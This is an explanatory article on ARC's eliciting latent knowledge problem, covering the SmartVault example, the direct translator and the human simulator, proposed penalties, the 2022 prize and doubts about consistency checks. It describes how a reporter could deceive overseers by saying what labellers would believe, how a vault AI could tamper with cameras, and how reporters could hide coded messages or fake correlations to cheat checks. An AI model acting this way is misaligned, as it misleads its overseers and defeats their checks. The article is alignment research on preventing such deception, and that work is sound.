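# ARC's eliciting latent knowledge problem and its doubts about consistency-based methods

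## What problem did ARC pose, and why can two different reporters look the same in training?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their builders intend. A model that has learned to make good predictions may rely on facts that never appear in its outputs, which are called its latent knowledge. The problem is how to train the model to answer questions using this knowledge, especially questions whose answers people can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave it its standard form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the research organisation that Paul Christiano founded. For each training method they examined, they described a possible situation in which the method produces a model that gives plainly wrong answers despite having the information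 needed for right ones. They left largely open how likely such situations are in practice.

### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators designed to keep a diamond safe. The actions that would stop a skilled burglar are too complicated for a person to devise, so an AI system chooses them. Its main component is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the forecasts look, and developers train another model to imitate those judgements. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and carries out the one whose forecast this second model scores highest.

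This loop refers only to footage of the diamond, so a sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, can score as well as one that keeps burglars out. More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour adding them but would rather not depend on them. The extra cameras may stop working against elaborate enough plans, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system they built to guard it.

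The predictor can only forecast correctly that the picture will stay the same after a burglar tampers with the camera if it accounts for the tampering somewhere in its computation. ARC therefore adds a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If its answers were honest, evaluators could reject any plan that involves tampering without understanding how the tampering worked.

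The baseline way to train a reporter uses only cases that people can judge. A weak AI runs the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and obvious. People answer questions about the resulting clips, and the reporter is trained on those answers. The hope is that it will keep answering honestly when the plans get harder to follow. ARC thought this was plausible at first glance, because the predictor already has to work out what is going on, and the most natural way to answer a question may be to translate that into words.

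### Two Bayes nets, two reporters

To show how the baseline could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a model of the world as linked variables, each with probabilities that depend on the variables leading into it. Here *v₁* is the first part of the video, *a* is the actions, *v₂* is the second part, and *z* is all the other variables, which could be anything from the voltage on a wire to the position of the diamond. The predictor fixes *v₁* and *a*, computes the probabilities of everything else, P(*z*, *v₂* | *v₁*, *a*), and outputs its forecast of *v₂*. If the camera will show a diamond only because a burglar has tampered with the camera, the tampering must appear somewhere in *z*.

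The person who labels the training clips also has a Bayes net, but with different variables, *h*, such as whether the diamond is in the room and whether anybody has touched the camera. The labeller sees the actions and both parts of the video, infers Q(*h* | *v₁*, *a*, *v₂*), where Q stands for the labeller's own probabilities, and answers from the variables in *h* that the question concerns.

ARC hopes to get a reporter it calls the direct translator. It uses a function *f* to turn the predictor's variables into the human's, *h* = *f*(*z*), and answers questions using the result. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". Then *f* searches the points for the diamond and picks the human category that contains its location.

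Training might instead produce the human simulator. It makes no use of *z*. It takes *v₁*, *a* and the forecast of *v₂*, computes Q(*h* | *v₁*, *a*, *v₂*), and so arrives at whatever the labeller would have believed after watching the clip. Put the same question, "Is the diamond still in the room?", to both reporters in three situations:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it reliably? |
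|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault keeps the burglar out | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The burglar carries the diamond off in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| The burglar rigs the camera to show a false picture, then takes the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters give identical answers on the safe diamond and the visible theft, so they have identical loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. They differ only on the hidden theft, which is the case the reporter is needed for. The labeller doesn't notice that theft and would give the same wrong answer as the human simulator, so the clip cannot enter the training set with a correct label. A human simulator would also report the diamond as safe when a plan deceives the camera, so the search would again favour tampering.

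Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter would result from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss. They do not claim that it would settle on the human simulator, but they want an argument that the outcome will be good before they rely on it.

Labelling errors always favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If a good fake fooled the labeller in five of 10,000 clips, the direct translator would make five mistakes when scored against the labels, and the human simulator would make none. Eliezer Yudkowsky had described much the same problem in Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article about teaching an AI the concept of a strawberry through one person's button presses. In one example, the labeller slips on a banana peel and hits the button while looking at a scarf. Facts about strawberries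 can't explain that label, but a model of the control room that includes the peel can. An AI that understands its surroundings well enough will always predict the labels best by modelling whatever causes the button to be pressed.

ARC sets this difficulty aside. It suggests that developers could cut the error rate by penalising only answers that are unambiguously worse than some alternative, training an AI critic to point out how a labeller might be mistaken, or finding the few clips with outsized influence on the reporter and relabelling them more carefully. It also reasons that a method that favoured the direct translator on perfect data would tolerate some small number of errors. Taking the problems in this order is sensible, but it means the rest of the analysis assumes cleaner data than anyone has. In one scenario ARC considers, the tolerable error rate is about one in a billion.

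### The builder and the breaker

ARC's method is a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor and the human reason there. The builder then says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad one that it could produce instead. The builder may reply that the breaker's world makes no sense. If the reply fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

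The reply sometimes has merit. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes one of his failure stories, in which an AI predicts everything by simulating physics in fine detail. He then realized that this cannot work when the computer running the simulation is part of the world it simulates. He had to rewrite the story around an AI that uses shortcuts and unfamiliar concepts, and he thought this version survived the objection.

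The breaker wins only with a wrong answer that meets three conditions. First, the model must understand the question, for instance well enough to predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case that bears on the meaning of the words. Second, the answer must be unambiguously wrong. A thief who swaps the diamond for a replica and runs off has clearly stolen it. ARC excludes puzzles about identity, such as whether it is still the same diamond after someone replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years. Third, the model must know that the answer is wrong. The best sign of this is that the model correctly predicts an event's observable consequences while its reporter denies that the event took place. The hidden theft meets all three conditions. Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition of knowledge and think they can do without one for now, because the failures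 they have found are too blatant to depend on the exact definition.

ARC rejects a strategy if it has a single counterexample, however improbable the world in which it occurs. The main reason for such a strict rule is ARC's fear that a technique that works on AI of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. The rule is also practical, because two people can test an idea on paper in far less time than it takes to run an experiment. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. Under this rule, saying that ARC has a counterexample to a strategy is a much weaker claim than saying that the strategy will not work.

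ARC accepts the objection that neither neural networks nor people run tidy inference over a Bayes net. It replies that a world in which the predictor did work that way is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, so a strategy meant to work for any predictor must work there too. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's announcement of a contest for new strategies, adds that the Bayes net is only one test case among several and that none of ARC's training strategies depends on it. Another test case is a predictor that deduces conclusions from premises generated by a neural network.

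Christiano and colleagues also worked out one case in something close to program code, set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Their imagined predictor tracks every cell, while people see only counts of live cells over large blocks and infer moving objects from them. The direct translator checks for the pattern of cells that makes up an object. The human simulator extracts the counts and reasons from them as a person would.

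The part of the reply that carries most weight, to my mind's eye of any sceptical engineer, concerns messiness.

Christiano argues in *My research methodology* that he knows of no alignment scheme that works because a model is complicated, so complicated reasoning is unlikely to rescue a scheme that fails on simple reasoning. This argument is persuasive, but it doesn't cover when a scheme would start to fail. ARC allows that a method that breaks at a billion parameters in the toy case might keep working up to a trillion in a realistic system.

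### Three attempts at better labels

If only the hidden theft separates the reporters, the natural remedy is to get correct labels for cases like it. Someone who tampers with the camera on purpose knows what happened, so ARC's builder first proposes that a trusted operator run the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and label the clips. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software weaknesses in the camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that they were exploited, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets the clip wrong, and training penalises it.

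But humans can still understand the operator's trick. A reporter could keep the human concepts and reason better with them, checking for all hundred weaknesses where the observer checked for three. It would then match the operator's label whenever the predictor had picked up the trick. When the predictor had missed it, this reporter would be wrong, but so would the direct translator, so no clip in the training set could be used to tell the two reporters apart. Their answers diverge later, if the search finds an attack that relies on something no human knows, such as a property of transistors that lets harmless-looking operations corrupt the camera's memory.

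The builder next tries to expand what humans know. Researchers have proposed several ways of using AI to extend human judgement, including debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which a person works on a hard task with AI assistants that handle parts of it. Christiano and colleagues make the generous assumption that such methods succeed and that the assistants do honest science and explain what they find. People could then stage and label attacks that had been too hard for them, and a reporter that simulated people with their earlier, more limited knowledge would fail.

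The breaker replies that gradient descent may reach some knowledge with far less computation than any process of inquiry that people can follow. This matters because ARC wants a solution that needs only slightly more computation than training the original system, so that nobody has an economic reason to choose the unsafe version. ARC compares a future version of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can explain why a given protein folds as it does. Training the explainer could take much more computation. If so, the available computation runs out while the predictor still has knowledge that people lack, and the bad reporter simulates people as they are at that point, including their assistants. ARC presents this argument as conjecture, and a builder would win the round by showing that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent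 can learn with a similar amount of computation.

Perhaps, then, people should adopt the models that gradient descent finds. Imitative generalisation, a speculative technique, searches through possible changes to the human's Bayes net. For each change, a learned function estimates how a person with AI assistants would predict the video after adopting it. The search selects the change that leads to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. A person using the improved net then labels the clips.

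This fails if the best-predicting model does not represent diamonds or robbers. Christiano explains why in *My research methodology*. Suppose the model describes the world at roughly the level of atoms, and one can read the video directly off that description. Adding a definition of which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond would lower the model's prior probability without improving its predictions, so the search would favor a model without it. Someone using that model could predict the video very well and still not know whether the diamond was in the room.

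### Ontology mismatch

In this literature, an ontology is the set of concepts in which a person or a model represents the world. The failure of imitative generalisation is a case of ontology mismatch. In the textbook example, one ontology consists of atoms and the other of solid objects, though Christiano and colleagues doubt that real mismatches will be so neat. An AI might also forecast events from broad social regularities without representing any individual's beliefs. They worry most about a mess that nobody would recognise as a set of concepts, and they point to large language models, in which researchers can identify some structures but not many others.

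ARC does not regard this as a dead end. If aliens gave us the program that simulates our universe, along with the renderer that turns it into video, we might match its parts to familiar things much faster than we could have discovered the program ourselves, and the right match might be obvious once we found it. But to train a reporter, we have to specify what makes a match right for any net we might encounter. A search for any mapping that agrees with the labels can return the human simulator, because it agrees with them too. ARC admits in a footnote that it has no precise account of what the translating function *f* should do, or of why such a function should exist. This is a real gap in the set-up, because although *f* is easy to write down in the diamond and Game of Life examples, its existence is an assumption elsewhere.

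The earliest account of the problem that ARC's researchers know of is *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which concerns an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world and may lose its meaning when the agent replaces that model. They give substantial credit to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where researchers worked on matching ontologies long before ARC did, and regard John Wentworth's "pointers problem" as essentially equivalent. *ARC's first technical report*, a short announcement, describes ARC's contribution as a range of possible approaches and a more precise discussion of why the problem seems hard.

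Each attempt to improve the labels ends with a reporter that simulates a better-informed human. Labels alone cannot expose this reporter, because the humans who provide them know no more than the human it simulates. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore suspects that better data will never be enough and that training must "open up the black box" by including a loss term that depends on the model's internal structure as well as its answers. If this suspicion is wrong, ARC thinks one likely reason is that the loss can be made computationally hard to game, perhaps by having the AI help compute it through consistency checks.

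## Can a penalty or a cleverer training scheme rule out the human simulator?

ARC's attempts at a loss term that depends on the model's internal structure all have the same form:

total loss = question-answering loss + λ × regulariser

The regulariser is a penalty based on the reporter's parameters or on how it computes its answers, and the positive number λ sets the penalty's weight. Christiano and colleagues use λ = 0.1 in their sketch code, but the exact value hardly matters if the labels contain no errors. The direct translator and the human simulator then have the same question-answering loss, so the one with the smaller penalty has the smaller total loss. With real labels, the human simulator can lower its question-answering loss by copying the labellers' mistakes. For the direct translator to have the smaller total, its penalty would have to be smaller by enough that λ times the difference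 exceeds that reduction.

### Complexity and computation time

The simplest candidate is a penalty on complexity, such as the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. The human simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world and a procedure for reasoning in it, whereas the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables. Developers could widen this gap in complexity by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether a given place contains a diamond. The translator would then need only a few definitions, while the simulator would still need most of the human model.

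But the length of those definitions depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from ours. Suppose the predictor works with low-level physics and the question is how many people are in a room. Each layer between the two descriptions, from rigid bodies to molecules, atoms and fields, may lengthen the definition of a person, until it is longer than the entire human model. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is unrealistic and that the definition could not keep growing forever, since the physical world has finite complexity, but they think other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect.

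The simulated human has AI assistants, and a bigger computing budget for the predictor means a bigger budget for them too, so the human model should grow with the predictor rather than stay fixed. But nothing guarantees that it grows as fast as the translation, so the penalty could still fail to rule out the human simulator.

ARC's Game of Life example allows a more exact comparison. The people in the example see only counts of live cells, from which they have inferred a short list of objects, each with a size, a way of moving and a rate of appearing. One object, E, has 13 live cells and moves along a row or column. The direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells for each object. For an object that spans *n* cells, the memory needed to store the pattern and the computation needed to check for it are both proportional to *n*. The human simulator needs only the rules for how objects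 behave, and ARC assumes that the memory and computation needed to store and reason with these rules grow more slowly than *n*.

So translation takes about *c* × *n* units of computation, for some constant *c*, and simulation takes *s*(*n*), where *s*(*n*)/*n* shrinks towards zero. Whatever the constants are, translation must take more computation than simulation once the object is large enough. This is unlikely to matter for an object of 13 cells, but it might for one of 13 billion.

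ARC assumes these growth rates rather than deriving them. For reasoning time, it assumes that people observe larger objects more coarsely. For storage, it assumes that the translator must list every cell, although a large object with a regular structure might have a much shorter description. The example shows how simulation could use fewer resources than translation, which is enough for a counterexample under ARC's rules, but it doesn't show how often this would happen.

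A penalty on computation time seems at first to fail in the same way. It might favor the direct translator, which can look up an answer, over the human simulator, which has to reason through the human model to answer even one question. But in a predictor with 10¹³ variables, looking up an answer may require consulting a great many of them.

Time differs from size because the direct translator can save time by reusing the predictor's reasoning. The human simulator has to start from the footage and work out what happened, which can be extremely hard. The predictor has already done this in its own terms, so the direct translator only has to translate the results. With hard enough training questions, the time saved might exceed the time translation takes.

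ARC's counterexample is a world in which the training questions are too easy. Some inference problems, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, are practically impossible to solve, but they give the translator no advantage if the predictor can't solve them either. The builder needs questions that people can label correctly, that the predictor has the information to answer, and that a simulator could answer only with great effort. Christiano and colleagues did not know how to produce such questions, but they could not rule out that a clever dataset would do it. They wrote that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones.

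### Early variables and matching predictors

Another penalty relies on the order in which the predictor computes things. The human simulator needs the predictor's forecast of the footage, which comes last, while the direct translator needs only the variables that describe the diamond, which come earlier, or "upstream". ARC therefore lets the reporter choose which of the predictor's internal values to read and penalizes it for all the computation that went into them. The penalty also covers the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could avoid it by reading the raw inputs and redoing the predictor's work.

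Suppose a burglar puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has worked it out. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the rip will be visible, because the labeller's belief depends on that.

But this penalty favours the earliest possible answer, and what people will believe can be settled before what is true. Suppose the burglar first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and only then decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, the labeller is bound to believe the diamond is safe, even though its fate is still undecided. A reporter can answer soonest by saying "safe" once it finds an argument either that the diamond will be there or that people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever saves computation on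 the training clips, the penalty favours it, and the reporter will miss the hidden theft.

Even so, this reporter is better than the pure human simulator, because it contains something like a direct translator with a bad shortcut attached. Christiano and colleagues suggested having a person with AI assistants play the same training game, learn the translation and the shortcuts as separate pieces, and then discard the shortcuts. The plan depends on penalties good enough that bad reporters typically contain a translator, which they considered plausible but less than 50% likely.

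ARC's fourth penalty assumes that a translator works with only one predictor, as a dictionary works for only one language. A translator might detect a diamond by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, and the same test would produce gibberish in a different predictor. The human simulator needs only the footage, so it would work with any predictor that stores footage in the same way. The penalty is therefore roughly the logarithm of the number of predictors with which a reporter gives plausible answers. Nobody can count them all, so the algorithm looks for a simpler predictor that still works with the reporter, and the penalty is larger the simpler that predictor is. There is reason to expect this to help, because a translator's parameters also carry information about the predictor, so describing the two together may take fewer parameters than describing the predictor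 and a human simulator.

The breaker responds with a human simulator that works with exactly one predictor, which earns the best possible score. This reporter stores a description of the predictor it expects, checks a random piece of the actual predictor against it before each answer, and outputs nonsense if the piece doesn't match. The checks take very little time. The only substantial addition to the reporter is the stored description, which may be short even when the predictor is enormous, just as a few physical laws can govern any number of atoms.

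The weak point in this counterexample is that the predictor must also describe how the world starts out, including the people in it and whatever the predictor has learned about their psychology, and that description may be long. ARC doubted that this would save the penalty but did not consider the question completely settled.

### The 2022 prize

In early 2022 ARC offered outsiders prizes for training strategies that handled every counterexample it had described so far, even if they did not solve ELK. To defeat such a strategy, the breaker would have to assume something new about the world. ARC offered $5,000 for any proposal that met this standard, and $50,000 for one that it had not considered and that either seemed sufficiently promising or needed a new idea to break.

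A strategy had to work even in a world where translation was arbitrarily complex and slow, simulation was easy, and no later action ever revealed the tampering. Entrants also had to deal with the cases in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. One concerned the idea of recognising hidden tampering by its similarity to clumsy, visible tampering. ARC imagined an AI that first computes a code from its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts the power to its motors if the AI departs from them. A small change to the plan would then prevent the tampering altogether instead of making it visible.

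The first round drew 30 proposals from 25 people, and ARC awarded $70,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. The largest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks, who proposed penalising reporters whose answers jump when the world has barely changed. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives final figures of 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, totalling $274,000. The average prize was about $7,800, and nobody won $50,000. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, but most explored approaches it had also considered.

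### What broke the proposals

Several entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since only the direct translator distinguishes a hidden theft from a safe diamond when the footage is identical. But a reporter can vary its answers this way without making them true. It can compute which situations a person would consider possible after seeing the footage, then use the predictor's internal state as a random seed, an arbitrary number, to pick one. Each answer still looks reasonable to the labeller. Because this counterexample needed only the existing assumption that simulating a human takes little computation, the best proposals of this kind received honourable mentions but no prizes.

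A natural fix is to reward the reporter for informative answers. A second AI uses the reporter's answers for some task, most often guessing the predictor's internal values, and the reporter scores well if its answers help. The Alignment Research Center credits sixteen individuals or teams with some version of this idea, far more than with any other.

This fails if training leads the two models to share a code. A reporter could hide a message in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions on which the labeller is unsure. Entrants tried to close these channels by allowing only a few answers and requiring them to be consistent with each other. The breaker then has to assume that the footage leaves many details open, and that a reporter can choose among them with little computation to spell out a message. ARC's extreme example is what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers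 can easily avoid questions about the moon, but wherever tampering is plausible, the footage also doesn't settle whether it happened, so the reporter could give whichever answer the code requires.

Abram Demski proposed using the reporter to intervene on the predictor. A person picks a question and supposes a different answer, such as that the diamond is gone. The algorithm finds the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter give this answer, reruns the later parts of the predictor's computation, and asks the reporter more questions. A person then judges whether the new answers are plausible. If the reporter is a direct translator, the change should remove the diamond from the predictor's picture of the world, with the expected consequences.

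ARC's counterexample is a reporter that treats one fixed part of the predictor as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If the intervention has altered the signal, the reporter decodes the alteration as an instruction, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates a person reasoning about that supposition. Writing a short message into the signal is a much smaller change than coherently removing a diamond, so the algorithm will select it, and the resulting answers will all seem plausible.

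To bridge the gap between the predictor and the human, other entrants proposed training a series of gradually stronger predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalising only the difference between one reporter and the next. For the weakest predictor, translation may well be the simplest way to answer. After that, a small update to the translator should incur a smaller penalty than a switch to simulation, which requires adding the human model. ARC compares this to a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will remain so because staying honest takes only small updates.

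However, a small change to the predictor can require a large change to the reporter. Suppose a predictor for the Game of Life tracks individual cells, then also starts tracking gliders, which are five-cell patterns that travel across the grid. It averages the two forecasts, giving the new one very little weight. The output barely changes, but the translator needs a complete second dictionary for the new method. If that dictionary is more complex than the human model, the simpler update is to simulate a human wherever the predictor uses the new method. A predictor that had learned to convert between its two methods would already contain part of the missing dictionary, so ARC also assumes that the predictor gains more from improving the new method than from learning to convert.

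ARC also discussed, outside its list of prize-winning strategies, extrapolating from better and better evaluators. Let *H*(1), *H*(2) and so on be evaluators who take increasing care, or have increasing time for research, and who eventually converge on the truth. Developers train the reporter on the first *N* and hope that it generalises to the truth. It may instead learn to simulate *H*(*M*), an evaluator later than any in the training data but still fallible. If simulating *H*(*M*) takes less computation than translation, training does nothing to prevent this.

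Tagging each label with its evaluator's number would help, because a reporter that always gave *H*(*M*)'s answers would fail to reproduce the earlier evaluators' mistakes. But a reporter could still fit the data by modelling how the labels depend on the number. If it were then given a number far larger than the process could have produced, it might assume the number arose by accident and answer badly.

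### How much depends on cheap simulation?

Nearly all these counterexamples assume that simulating a person's conclusions is far easier than translating the predictor's. The early-answering reporter is a partial exception, since it depends mainly on the labeller's belief being settled before the truth is. Because most of the strategies failed under the same assumption, the long list of failures is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks, and a method that made simulation reliably hard could revive many of them together.

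In some cases ARC needed more than this premise. It called the hidden code in open details a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption", and so awarded prizes to the proposals that forced it to make that assumption. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an anonymous entrant called P, proposed compressing the predictor's state until it could still be used to answer many questions but no longer to predict what people would believe. ARC replied that a compressor could keep only a brief encoding of what a human would conclude. It was unsure of this reply, because finding the best such encoding might mean going through every possible world, and ARC did not know whether that was computationally feasible. It expected the best compressor in practice to translate in some places and simulate in others.

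Christiano and colleagues first thought the core of the problem was finding any loss function that prefers the direct translator. By the time they published, they believed several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of the counterexample, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty. If they had to protect a powerful system at short notice, they would train many reporters with different mixtures of penalties and distrust any plan if even one of them reported tampering. They thought this might plausibly handle ontology mismatch in practice, but would almost certainly break down for large enough models that do their own learning or planning internally.

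ARC later shifted its attention from reporters to explanations of the predictor's behaviour. *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes scientists with two sensors 25 cells apart, the second of which often fires 100 steps after the first. They want to know when a glider is the cause. ARC originally hoped to find the simplest explanation of this pattern inside the predictor and to count a new case as a glider only if the explanation covered it. It judged that this worked better than other ways of regularising a reporter, but not always. It turned instead to searching for any explanation that accounts for most of the pattern in the training data but not for the new case. If one exists, the detector flags the case as a possible anomaly. ARC acknowledged that this detector could be useful without solving ELK, since it might also flag a real glider that had formed in an unusual way.

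## Why did ARC doubt that consistency picks out what a model believes?

A human simulator produces the most believable story for each clip separately, so its stories may not fit together. Christiano and colleagues proposed using a consistency check to exploit this. The check compares a reporter's answers across many situations and penalises combinations that a person finds implausible. Suppose two plans involve nearly the same actions and footage, but the tampering is visible in only one. A reporter that describes tampering in the visible case and denies it in the other is probably reporting what people would notice.

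ARC meant the consistency penalty to supplement labelled training, and it is added to the loss like the other regularisers. In ARC's sketch, the algorithm picks a quantity, such as the diamond's location, and lists its possible values. It samples many of the predictor's forecasts, gets the reporter's answer for each, and tallies the answers into a probability distribution. A person then scores how implausible that distribution would be if the reporter were a direct translator. The individual answers don't need labels, so the tally can include hidden thefts, which people would label wrongly.

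The hope that such a penalty would favour honesty rests on an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In the analogy, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may lie. With a moderate amount of memory, a single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say, so the verifier can't learn anything that would take more memory than that to check. If there are two provers who can't confer, neither knows which question the other has received. They need a story that holds up under every possible pair of questions, and in general they can't construct one even in exponential time. Honesty is then the best strategy for many more problems. A reporter is in a similar position when it answers about one randomly chosen clip without knowing which others the check will include.

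This is only an analogy, because the theorem concerns claims with an exact mathematical definition, and nobody has defined "a diamond is in the room" that way.

### A worked example

Christiano and colleagues give a numerical example in which a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault intervenes. Across all plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that the diamond appears safe. Some plans also have a property X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, which can corrupt neighbouring locations and eventually the camera. People can notice X but don't know what it does. Given X, the predictor assigns a 49% probability to tampering and 1% to a real defence, while people assign 1% to each. The predictor therefore assigns a probability of about 50% to the diamond looking safe, while people assign about 2%.

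The human simulator takes its forecasts from the predictor and its interpretation of them from people. Whenever the diamond looks safe, a person considers tampering and a real defence about equally likely. The diamond looks safe in half of the forecasts, so the simulator reports each explanation about 25% of the time. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the footage.

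| Given X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | about 25% |
| Real defence | 1% | about 25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | about 0.5% | about 6% |
| Both, as reported | about 0.5% | about 0.25% |

ARC gives 0.5% as the simulator's last figure, but that is the probability a person assigns to both events once the diamond looks safe. Multiplying it by the 50% chance that the diamond looks safe gives 0.25%. The correction doesn't change ARC's point, since it means the simulator's two events coincide even more rarely than ARC's figure implies.

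The effect arises because the human and the predictor disagree about how likely the diamond is to look safe. Let *s* be the predictor's probability that it looks safe given X, and *h* the human's. Let *a* and *b* be the human's probabilities for tampering and defence, which the human treats as independent. The simulator then reports tampering with probability *sa*/*h*, defence with probability *sb*/*h*, and both with probability *sab*/*h*. Dividing the probability of both by the product of the separate probabilities gives *h*/*s*, here 2%/50%, or 1/25. If the human and the predictor agreed, the ratio would be 1 and there would be no correlation to reveal the simulator. If the human overestimated how often the diamond would look safe, the ratio would exceed 1 and the correlation would be positive.

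A developer can therefore predict the direction of the simulator's correlation by comparing how often the diamond looks safe with how often people expect it to look safe, and then penalise correlations in that direction. Real events may also be correlated, for instance because the vault has the resources either to defend the diamond or to tamper, but not both. ARC argues that the simulator's correlation would still be more negative than the translator's.

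### Playing the "look consistent" game

Under this penalty, a bad reporter has to pass whatever checks people can apply across clips. The penalty fails if the reporter can cheat using less computation than translating would take.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to cheat the checks. Otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth, but people ordinarily need more than consistency to decide what is true. They often have several stories that fit the evidence, and they choose partly by preferring simple theories that have worked before. In the diamond example, plans with X make the diamond look safe far more often than people expect, so X must help with either tampering or defence, but people can't tell which.

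This part of the argument extends to unsupervised methods such as contrast-consistent search, although ARC didn't discuss objectives with no labels at all. Labels on easy clips at least rule out reporters that get those clips wrong. An objective based only on consistency doesn't rule them out if their answers fit together, and it provides even less basis for separating the direct translator from the human simulator.

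In the worked example, a reporter could cheat by starting from the simulator's probabilities and finding a property of the current plan, such as X, that would produce a telltale correlation between two other properties. It would then adjust its answers to offset that correlation without changing what they imply about the footage. With the numbers above, it could report tampering and defence at about 29% each and both together at about 9%. The two would then look independent, and the diamond would still look safe half the time. But the reporter would give a real defence a probability of 29%, while the predictor gives it 1%.

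To know which way to adjust, the reporter has to find out whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe given X. This step takes the most computation. The obvious method is to run the predictor on several plans with property X, which takes more computation as the predictor grows, so translation might take less.

ARC's answer is an intermediate model, somewhat better than the human's and far smaller than the predictor. Where the intermediate model disagrees with the human model, the human is probably wrong, so the reporter can use the disagreement to find the direction of the error. ARC imagines a human model of size *N*, an intermediate model of size 2*N* and a predictor of size 10¹² × *N*. If compute is proportional to size, a million runs of the intermediate model take 1/500,000 of the compute needed to run the predictor once.

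But the intermediate model has to detect the same human errors as the check. If only the full predictor represents what X does to the camera, a model twice the size of the human's can't be used to work out which correlation to fake. ARC gives no general reason to expect a suitable model to exist, though under its own rules one possible world containing such a model is enough for a counterexample. It also calls its account of the cheating strategy a rough sketch, and would want to specify both the checks and the strategy precisely before concluding that the method fails. It describes the whole argument as "very far from watertight" and thinks it quite possible that some consistency check gives direct translation a large computational advantage.

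ARC mentions in a footnote that the cheating reporter can score better than the honest one, which may be just as serious a problem. People's models of the world contain systematic errors, so the honest reporter's answers will sometimes look odd to them, while the cheating reporter can push its answers further in whatever direction lowers the penalty. ARC had very little idea whether this would make consistency-based methods fail.

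ARC also had not settled what consistency means. The simplest version compares the reporter's answers with conditional probabilities that people already know, such as the chance that a block will stay where it is for another moment. The test has to tolerate human mistakes without becoming so loose that everything passes, and ARC thought the right test might not involve probabilities at all. ARC did not consider this the main obstacle, because even with a simple check that the honest reporter passed exactly, it would not have known how to turn that check into a training algorithm.

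### Continuity and agreement

Sam Marks's proposal from the 2022 contest applies the same idea to situations that differ only slightly. The Alignment Research Center illustrates it with a robber who blocks the camera by raising a screen that plays a film of the diamond in place. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up entirely between two frames. Almost nothing has changed since the ninth attempt, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers. The human simulator, however, switches to reporting that the diamond is safe after reporting a theft nine times.

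Penalizing such jumps requires measuring how much the world has changed, and the obvious measure is the distance between the predictor's internal states. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the stored text but reverses its meaning, so an honest translator's answers would jump too.

Forcing the predictor to use a smoother representation may not help, because the world doesn't always change smoothly. For example, a small change in a ball's momentum can lead to an abrupt change in its position a few seconds later. ARC had found no definition of continuity that reliably favoured the translator, though it did not argue that none exists.

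Other entrants suggested training many reporters, on different data or from different random starting points, and keeping those that agreed with the rest. This can only help if some of the reporters are already direct translators. ARC thought getting even one direct translator would provide most of the benefit, so the proposal assumes most of what it is meant to deliver. If training favours human simulators, they will form the majority, and selecting for agreement will favour them further.

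ARC's practical advice is to take a warning of tampering seriously even if only one reporter in an ensemble gives it, rather than to rely on agreement among the reporters. A reporter that works on the training clips but fails elsewhere has most likely drifted towards what people would believe, so an alarm that people would not have raised deserves attention. This reasoning fails if developers train any of the reporters to raise alarms or to differ from the others.

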